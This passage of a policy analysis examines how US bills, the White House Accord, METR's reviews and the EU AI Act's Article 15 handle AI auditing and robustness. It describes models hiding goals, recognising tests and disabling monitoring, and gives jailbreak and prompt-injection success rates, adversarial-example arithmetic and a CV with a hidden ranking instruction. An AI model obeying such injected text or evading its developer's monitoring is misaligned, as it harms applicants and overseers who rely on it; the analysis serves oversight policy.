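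After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department, which does not yet exist, would set rules for what it must find before giving that approval. Those rules could require a safety case, controls that officials can inspect, or proof that the model is aligned.

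### A duty of care with a power to block

A Senate draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block models. The duty can rest on what a developer did, which a court can judge using evidence of the precautions that were available. Blocking a model before it has harmed anyone requires predicting whether it will, so the result may depend on who has to prove what.

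Federal law has precedents for putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer and for putting it on the regulator. Under drug law, the manufacturer must show that a drug is safe for its stated use, and the Food and Drug Administration must refuse the drug if the tests do not show this. In the *Benzene* case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on the chemical benzene because the agency had not first found a significant risk at existing levels. The leading opinion said the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and could err on the side of caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

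Suppose officials have tested the accounts model and found no deception, but believe it recognised the tests. If the government has the burden of proof, it probably cannot block the model on that ground alone. If the developer must prove the model honest, officials have to block it and every competing model. A rule between the two would let officials block a model when they find a specific danger that the developer has not adequately controlled, such as an ability to defeat the developer's monitoring. Officials could make that finding with present methods, at least when the ability shows up in tests.

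### Why the bills have not passed

Most opposition to the Sanders–Casar bill has had little to do with whether officials could test for the traits it bans. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race the United States must win against China. His administration has preferred voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

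People who worry about AI are also divided over the bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which later joined the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. He still wanted the agency he had recommended in 2023 and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until people understood regulation and alignment better.

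A perfect test for deception would not satisfy Trump or the critics who fear falling behind China. An official who had to confirm that a dangerous capability was gone would get no help from a large majority in Congress. Legislators could resolve much of Schlangen's complaint about undefined terms by redrafting, without any scientific advance.

In November 2026, Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Officials could investigate self-improvement more easily than a model's goals, because a company's records show which research its models did and how much computing power they used. Officials would still need a definition of the term, which the September bill uses once without explaining. A definition that included every engineer who uses AI to write code would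 cover most of the industry.

Sanders renewed his call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

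## What can an outside auditor certify?

Several of the federal bills would have government officials examine frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would instead give most of that work to private auditors. They released a broad draft in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill in July.

What an auditor can honestly certify depends on whether the audit covers compliance or adequacy. Suppose the developer of the accounts model publishes a safety framework that promises 3,000 simulated payments before each release and names an executive who will read the results. A compliance auditor can use the logs and an interview to check whether the developer ran the tests and the executive read the results. An adequacy auditor has to judge whether 3,000 tests and one executive are enough to make the release safe, which requires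 predicting how the model will behave in use, including in situations nobody has tested.

Compliance audits are still useful. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have reported how the company had interpreted its own rule before anyone complained. But a clean audit doesn't reveal much about the model if the framework requires little of the company.

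### The June draft and the July bill

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require both kinds of audit. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these private bodies to assess AI developers or models.

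The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would separate compliance audits from assessments of adequacy. Any competent third party could do the compliance audit, as long as neither it nor the developer had a financial interest in the other. Only a licensed verifier could assess adequacy, and only the biggest developers would need one. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would issue the licences.

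| | June draft | July bill: compliance audit | July bill: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
| Who audits | A licensed verifier | A third party, no licence needed | A licensed verifier |
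| What the auditor examines | Compliance and adequacy | Whether the developer followed its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are adequate |
| How often | Twice a year | Once a year | At least every six months |

In both texts, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Both use the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 and cover harm from a model that evades its developer's control.

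This test of adequacy sets no fixed limit on risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $50 billion of benefits and thinks the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The precautions are adequate if the chance of the catastrophe is below 5%. If the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the chance has to be below 0.25%. A model with larger expected benefits may lawfully be more dangerous. The verifier also has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which depends partly on whether the model has a hidden goal. One careful verifier might put it at 0.1% and another at 3%, and neither could prove the other wrong.

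### Who could get a licence?

Before licensing a verifier, the under secretary would have to find that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. No existing method can ensure that for the risk that a model has hidden goals, so an official who read the words strictly could not license anyone. Under the July bill, the duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the first suitable licence, so developers would then never have to hire one. Under the June draft, the duty starts a year after enactment whether or not any licensed verifier exists, so developers could break the law because there was nobody to hire.

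The sponsors presumably expect a looser reading, under which a verifier qualifies by using the best methods available. Both texts support this reading, because they require applicants to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology and require officials to revoke a licence if the methods become obsolete. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a plan adequate to support a reasoned judgement.

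Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. The bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic losses unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would accept the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but this protection leaves the licence as the main thing a careless verifier stands to lose.

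### After an adverse finding

Under the July bill, a verifier that finds a weakness recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. The bill contains no penalty for responding but rejecting the recommended corrections, although the under secretary's regulations could make some of them compulsory.

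If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Wilfully breaking an order can bring ten years in prison. In the June draft, the verifier instead refers imminent dangers to the attorney general, and only when they result from a developer's failure to comply.

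If the developer challenges a provisional order, the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it. A verifier who caught a model disabling its monitoring could supply such evidence. A report saying only that tests could not exclude a hidden goal would probably be inadequate, because the same is true of every frontier model. The secretary's emergency power therefore depends on someone detecting a danger, and a model could stay in use without proof that it is aligned.

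LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 as its latest action.

### Licensing the people who will invent the tests

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, accepts that the science needed for verification is missing. A Fathom staff member writes in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and that the few independent laboratories are far from having the science that serious oversight needs. Fathom proposes creating organisations whose business is to develop and apply that science. It says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing verifiers lets methods change with the technology, whereas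 a technical standard fixed in a statute would soon be out of date.

The point about speed is convincing, because a verifier could adopt a better auditing tool next month, while Congress might take years to rewrite a test. Guaranteed customers could also pay for research that nobody funds well now. But licensing verifiers doesn't give them a method for detecting hidden goals, and they would have to deliver opinions every six months while they looked for one.

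Most of the public opposition is about other issues. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that House Democrats' commission on AI thought the June draft fell short of what the situation required.

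The history of credit rating agencies suggests a more direct objection to private verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators recognised certain agencies, and the banks that issued mortgage securities chose among them and paid them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies were also judging products with a short and misleadingly good record, as a verifier of frontier models would be. Under the July bill, developers would choose among licensed verifiers. Only a handful of developers would be large enough to need one, so a verifier that lost a client could lose much of its income.

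The sponsors anticipated part of this problem, so their bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report by Congress's auditors on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. It would be a stronger protection if the government assigned a verifier to each developer and collected the fee itself, because verifiers would then have no incentive to please the developer.

States have begun to try the idea, and Fathom's article mentions bills, studies and pilot schemes "from California to Connecticut". California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed voluntary certification by private bodies. Certified developers would have had some protection in injury lawsuits. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets up licensed verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers over catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's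 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the bill's targets. A voluntary scheme might survive, because the bill overrides only obligations. If it did not, Congress would be choosing one national system before any state had shown whether verifiers can do the job.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have meanwhile promised to hire auditors without a statute requiring it. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor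 or evaluator should then assess whether the controls are working, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems found.

The external auditor's job here is to assess the company's controls for detecting misalignment, which goes beyond checking compliance but stops short of assessing the model itself. American law already requires something similar in finance, where the auditors of larger listed companies give an opinion on the controls over the accounts. An auditor can test a payment control by submitting a false invoice, and could test alignment monitoring by planting misbehaviour and seeing whether the company notices. However, experiments with planted behaviours have shown that catching planted faults does not establish how many natural ones the monitoring would miss.

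*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for having standards to audit against. Each company will apparently write those standards itself, although the six have agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones.

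The December commitments do not specify how a company should measure alignment, how much access the auditor gets, or how confident the auditor must be in its opinion. Stan notes that they also set no date for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". A company could keep every promise by hiring an auditor to check that its monitoring software was switched on. The accord also leaves the company free to give the auditor full access and publish the result.

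### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by letting METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied a revised version partway through. METR reviewed both versions and listed the differences between its two reviews.

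METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the work to Google, Meta and OpenAI, and covered risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. It opens with a statement that redactions hide nothing important to its conclusions except where the text says so. Such a statement is useful in any confidential audit, because readers who can't see the evidence at least learn whether the missing part mattered.

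METR's October 2026 review is the fullest trial so far of an adequacy audit. It covers the part of Anthropic's August risk report in which the company argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR's conclusion therefore rests mainly on a claim about capability, which tests can support fairly well, and it will weaken as the models improve.

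METR did not accept that Anthropic had shown its models to be aligned, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed. This limits how much anyone should learn from its verdict. Suppose a reader is initially 80% sure that the risk is low, and that a review like this finds the risk low 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A verdict of "low" should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%.

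After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only that report probably came away too optimistic. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to such material, whereas METR needed Anthropic's consent. A licensed verifier with METR's findings could reasonably report that the precautions were adequate for now, recommend better monitoring and set out its doubts. It could not certify that the models were aligned, and the bill does not require it to.

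### What employees may tell an auditor

Auditors also depend on people inside a company who know which records to ask for. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

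The public evidence does not settle who is right. A developer has good reasons to control some information, such as unpatched security flaws, and an employee who ignores those controls can do damage. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees now have reason to be cautious with outside evaluators. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

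The July bill would give verifiers a right to timely access to a developer's staff, but an employee who fears being fired may answer only the exact question asked. The June draft had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill does not. Whistleblower protection is not among the subjects on which the July bill lists itself as overriding state law, so California's protections would probably survive. Congress could also require each developer and verifier to agree in writing, before an audit starts, on what staff may disclose and to whom. Employees would then know what they could say, and a company that punished a permitted disclosure would find it hard to call that disclosure a breach of trust.

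### Grades of assurance and the expectation gap

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the developer's information on trust. At Level 4, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends Level 1 as a general baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

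These grades would make the White House Accord much more informative, because a company would have to disclose whether its auditor had spent two weeks reading documents or six months inside its systems. But they mainly measure how well the auditor is protected against a dishonest or careless company. An auditor at the top level could confirm that nobody had altered the test results and still not know whether the model had recognised that it was being tested, so a high grade does not show that the model itself is honest.

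Accountants have long known that readers expect more from an audit than it provides, and they call this the "expectation gap". Many investors think a clean opinion means that a company is sound and free of fraud, but an auditor who gives reasonable assurance promises less than that. In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts: poor work by auditors, standards that require less than the public could reasonably expect, and expectations that no auditor could meet.

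All three problems could arise with the accounts model. Its auditor might neglect to open the test logs. The law might require only a compliance audit even though an adequacy assessment was feasible. Or a customer might read "independently verified" and conclude that the model will never lie about a telephone call. Licensing and better statutes can reduce the first two problems, but the third depends largely on how auditors word their opinions. An honest auditor might write that the developer ran the tests it had promised, that the program for blocking unconfirmed payments worked in every trial, and that the audit found no sign of deception but might have missed it.

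## Can anyone meet the EU's duty of robustness against attack?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who try to manipulate them. Companies that sell these systems in the European Union may therefore find it harder than a careful auditor would to avoid promising that a model will withstand every attack. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but this duty will not apply before December 2027.

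A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to the accounts model. But if its developer also sold a version that reads and ranks job applications, that version would be high-risk, and an applicant could attack it by hiding an instruction in their CV to rank them first.

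Read literally, the duty requires the developer to show that no CV anyone could write would manipulate the model. The 3/*n* rule is of little use for this absence claim, because attackers search for the inputs that testers missed.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the article's five paragraphs, most of which contain words that limit the duty.

| Paragraph | What it requires | Words that limit it |
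|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | An "appropriate level" |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement | "As appropriate" |
| 3 | The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it | None |
| 4 | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | "As resilient as possible" |
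| 5 | Resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | None on the main duty; technical solutions must be "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks, and include listed measures "where appropriate" |

Paragraph 2 implies that the science is incomplete, since companies must reach an appropriate level of robustness while the Commission is still encouraging other bodies to work out how to measure it. Paragraph 3 requires companies to state a figure for accuracy but not for resistance to attack, so an employer could learn how well the hiring system ranks honest CVs but nothing about how it handles dishonest ones.

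Paragraph 4 mainly concerns accidents. It suggests backup systems and requires developers to control feedback loops. Such a loop could arise if the hiring system kept learning from the careers of people it had recommended. Paragraph 5 concerns deliberate attacks. Researchers often use "robustness" for both accidents and attacks, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons.

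The attacks listed in paragraph 5 could all affect the hiring system. In data poisoning, someone slips false examples into the training data, perhaps so that the model learns to favour graduates of one university. In model poisoning, someone tampers with a pretrained component that the developer obtained elsewhere. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause the finished model to make a mistake, such as the CV with the hidden instruction. A confidentiality attack extracts private information, such as an earlier applicant's address. The list ends with "model flaws", which covers weaknesses in the model's design.

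The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers a dishonest applicant. It is less clear whether it covers a recruiter with a paid account who talks the model into doing something the developer forbids.

Under Article 8, companies must meet all these requirements taking into account the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A company therefore does not break the law by lacking a defence that nobody has invented.

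### Who checks the system, and against what

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets legal requirements. For a hiring system, the provider does this without outside review: it checks its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. For most uses on the Act's list, only the provider confirms before sale that the system resists attack.

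National authorities can investigate later. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also says that several points must be judged in context, including whether the provider's tests cover all relevant scenarios and whether its protections are strong enough.

Harmonised standards could replace much of that judgement with specific criteria. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, then publishes a reference to each finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard listed there gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

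According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. Because this standard concerns how a company organises its work, a developer could follow every clause and still sell a hiring system that obeys the instruction in the CV.

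The standard most relevant to paragraph 5, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It covers the attacks named in the article and is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given security objective. It went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and its listed publication date is January 12, 2027.

Whoever writes those criteria will in effect decide how many successful attacks a hiring system may suffer and still count as resilient. That choice is partly political, so outsiders should be able to see how the drafters make it. On November 27, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

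### What the Commission's advisers had told it

The Commission had heard about the technical difficulties before it proposed the Act. An expert group it had appointed, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines listed "technical robustness and safety", including resilience to attack, as one of seven requirements. They also warned that traditional testing is not enough for AI systems, because some faults appear only with realistic data, and asked for safety measures in proportion to the risk.

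The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published a blunter assessment. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) wrote that tools were "not yet available to properly guarantee the right behaviour of AI-based systems". They said that methods for mathematically proving a network's properties could not yet handle large networks, and that nobody could strictly guarantee security against malicious actors. Systems that keep learning might behave very differently after a few updates, so they asked whether certificates should expire. They still recommended certification, based on a risk assessment and extensive testing. In critical settings without a secure technical solution, they wanted a person to make the final decision.

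Hamon and colleagues listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws as typical weaknesses of machine learning. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its draft of Article 15 named the same three. The match suggests that the drafters knew the research, but it does not prove that they took the categories from the report, because researchers commonly used them.

During the negotiations, legislators added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list of attacks. They also softened the duty about errors and faults from "resilient" to "as resilient as possible", but did not soften the main duty about attacks in the same way.

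In September 2023, while those negotiations continued, the Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* explained how providers might comply. It argued that the duty applies to the whole system and not directly to the model inside it, so providers could make up for a model's weaknesses with other protections. But the paper added that this might not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to comply.

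The EU adopted the duty after its own scientists had warned that some systems might not meet it. Legislators could reasonably accept that result, since a safety law may be right to keep a system off the market if nobody can secure it and its failure would do serious harm.

### Why small changes can fool a model

Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make an accurate image classifier give the wrong answer. Hamon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a school bus, which the classifier confidently mislabels after changes that a person can hardly see.

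These changes work partly because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of them, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. A simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results to get a score. An attacker could then shift every number by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the score. The score would rise by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9, which could easily change the answer.

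Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because most of the shifts cancel out. A tester who adds random noise could therefore find nothing wrong with a classifier that an attacker can fool at will. Real networks are more complicated than this one, but around any picture they often behave similarly enough for the attack to work.

Keeping the model secret does not protect it much from attack. Hamon and colleagues explain that an attacker can build an approximate copy by sending the model well-chosen queries, and that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another.

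Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. Defensive distillation, which makes a network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in its input, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that defeated it every time. Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partially. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

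The usual mistake was to test a new defence with old attacks. The inventors observed how well the defence stopped attackers who had not adapted to it, but readers took the result to apply to all attackers.

Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it the correct answers, has lasted better. By 2024, the best classifier trained this way was right about 74% of the time under strong attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories. That is progress, but the classifier still fails on about a quarter of the pictures, even though the attacker may change each pixel's color values only slightly.

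### A mathematical guarantee for small changes

Certified robustness avoids the race between attackers and defenders by proving that no change below a certain size can alter an answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to do this for large image classifiers with a method called randomized smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

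Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and *pB* the probability that it receives the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the total change to the picture is smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. An attacker who changes the picture by an amount *d* shifts every noisy copy by *d*. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's value on that scale by *d*/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two values become equal when *d* = *R*.

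For σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each of its numbers, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, so the size of the change is √3, or about 1.73, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

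More noise would extend the guarantee but make the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer against any change smaller than 0.5 for only 49% of the test pictures. They also had to estimate the probabilities by classifying up to 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which left a small chance of error in each certificate.

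The guarantee doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, a picture rotated by a few degrees or poisoned training data. It also ensures only that the answer will stay the same, so the answer can still be wrong.

Certification is harder still for text, because a change as small as adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers have adapted certification to language models in limited ways. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed deleting pieces of a request and running a safety filter on what remains. If the filter would catch a harmful request on its own, an attacker cannot hide that request by adding text up to a fixed length. This guarantee would be of little use for the hiring system, because the applicant writes the whole CV and there is no original version to compare it with.

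### Attacks on language models

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer forbids, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as the applicant's CV.

Defences for language models have largely failed as those for image classifiers did. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers including Nasr and Carlini, reported tests of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. According to the papers that introduced them, most of these defences stopped almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

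Developers have made attacks less reliable, but attackers who can retry still often succeed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from testing the model against strong prompt injections. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred, 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for a hundred would have been 99%, so the model evidently resisted some kinds of attack consistently.

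At a rate of 4.7%, if 1,000 applicants each tried one hidden instruction on the hiring system, about 47 would fool the model. An applicant with access to the same model at home could practise a hundred times before submitting a CV.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. But the effort required was rising. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Developers have since released stronger models, which may resist attacks better, but attackers can use stronger models too.

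### Is the duty impossible or only proportionate?

If "resilient" means that attacks never succeed, no known system that relies on a language model complies with paragraph 5. The wording gives this strict reading some support, because legislators wrote "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 but left out that phrase in paragraph 5, and lawyers usually assume that such differences are deliberate. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

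The rest of the article fits better with a duty to make a proportionate effort. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. The law firm Lewis Silkin also finds an element of proportionality in paragraph 5, because the technical solutions it requires must suit the risks and circumstances. The recital on cyberattacks, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise calls for security "appropriate to the risks" and mentions the computer infrastructure around the model. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret a law.

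The list of measures in paragraph 5 may be the best argument that the law does not require every attack to fail. Providers must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and they would have nothing to respond to or resolve if every attack failed.

On this reading, the developer of the hiring system does not need a model that always ignores hidden instructions. The developer could strip any text that a human reader would not see, have a separate program flag CVs that address instructions to a computer, and have a recruiter check the highest-ranked candidates. Suppose the model obeys 5% of hidden instructions and the other measures catch 90% of those cases. Out of 1,000 manipulated CVs, about five would succeed instead of 50. This assumes that the CVs that fool the model are no better than others at evading the checks. An applicant who knew about the checks could design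 a CV to defeat both the model and the checks, so the developer would need to test the system against people trying to do that.

Some evidence suggests that protections around a model can work well. In early 2025, Anthropic tested separate programs that screened a model's inputs and outputs. They reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. Because the protections made attacks much harder but did not stop them all, they would fail the duty under the strict reading but could meet it under the proportionate one.

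The proportionate reading is more convincing, although the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide. It makes the duty possible to meet for many systems, but also vaguer. The provider of a hiring system assesses its own compliance, so it can decide that modest protections are appropriate, and an authority may not examine that decision until something goes wrong.

The Joint Research Centre's warning also remains relevant. A recruiter has time to recheck a suspicious CV, but a system that ranks emergency calls, which is also on the high-risk list, may have to act within seconds. If callers could manipulate it and nobody could review its decisions in time, perhaps no proportionate measure would make it safe enough to sell.

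### Why the EU postponed the duty

Providers of systems on the high-risk list originally had to comply by August 2, 2026, and providers of systems in regulated products by August 2, 2027. The Commission proposed a delay on November 19, 2025, as part of a wider package of changes to digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the deadlines to December 2, 2027, for listed systems and August 2, 2028, for systems in regulated products.

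The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, says that compliance became more burdensome than expected because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment procedures. It does not give the difficulty of resisting attacks as a reason.

Immature science may still have contributed to the delay, since it is hard to write objective criteria for a property that nobody can measure well. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the standard on quality management was also late. Neither that standard nor the appointment of a national authority depends on a method of defeating adversarial examples.

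The Commission had wanted the duties to start only when standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, but the duties will start even if no standard on attacks is ready. Without one, each provider would have to justify its own choice of protections, unless the Commission used its power to issue technical specifications. Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks Brussels has only gained time.

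Systems that are already on sale may never have to meet Article 15. If the developer lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring system in November 2027, it can generally keep selling that system to private employers without meeting the article, as long as the design does not change significantly. Attackers will keep improving their methods, but significantly redesigning the system to resist them would bring it under all the duties for high-risk systems. This gives the developer a reason to keep the old design.

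## What do EU rules ask about the tendencies of the largest models?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025, to companies that provide the largest general-purpose models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its main duties. Providers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks and their sources. They must also report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

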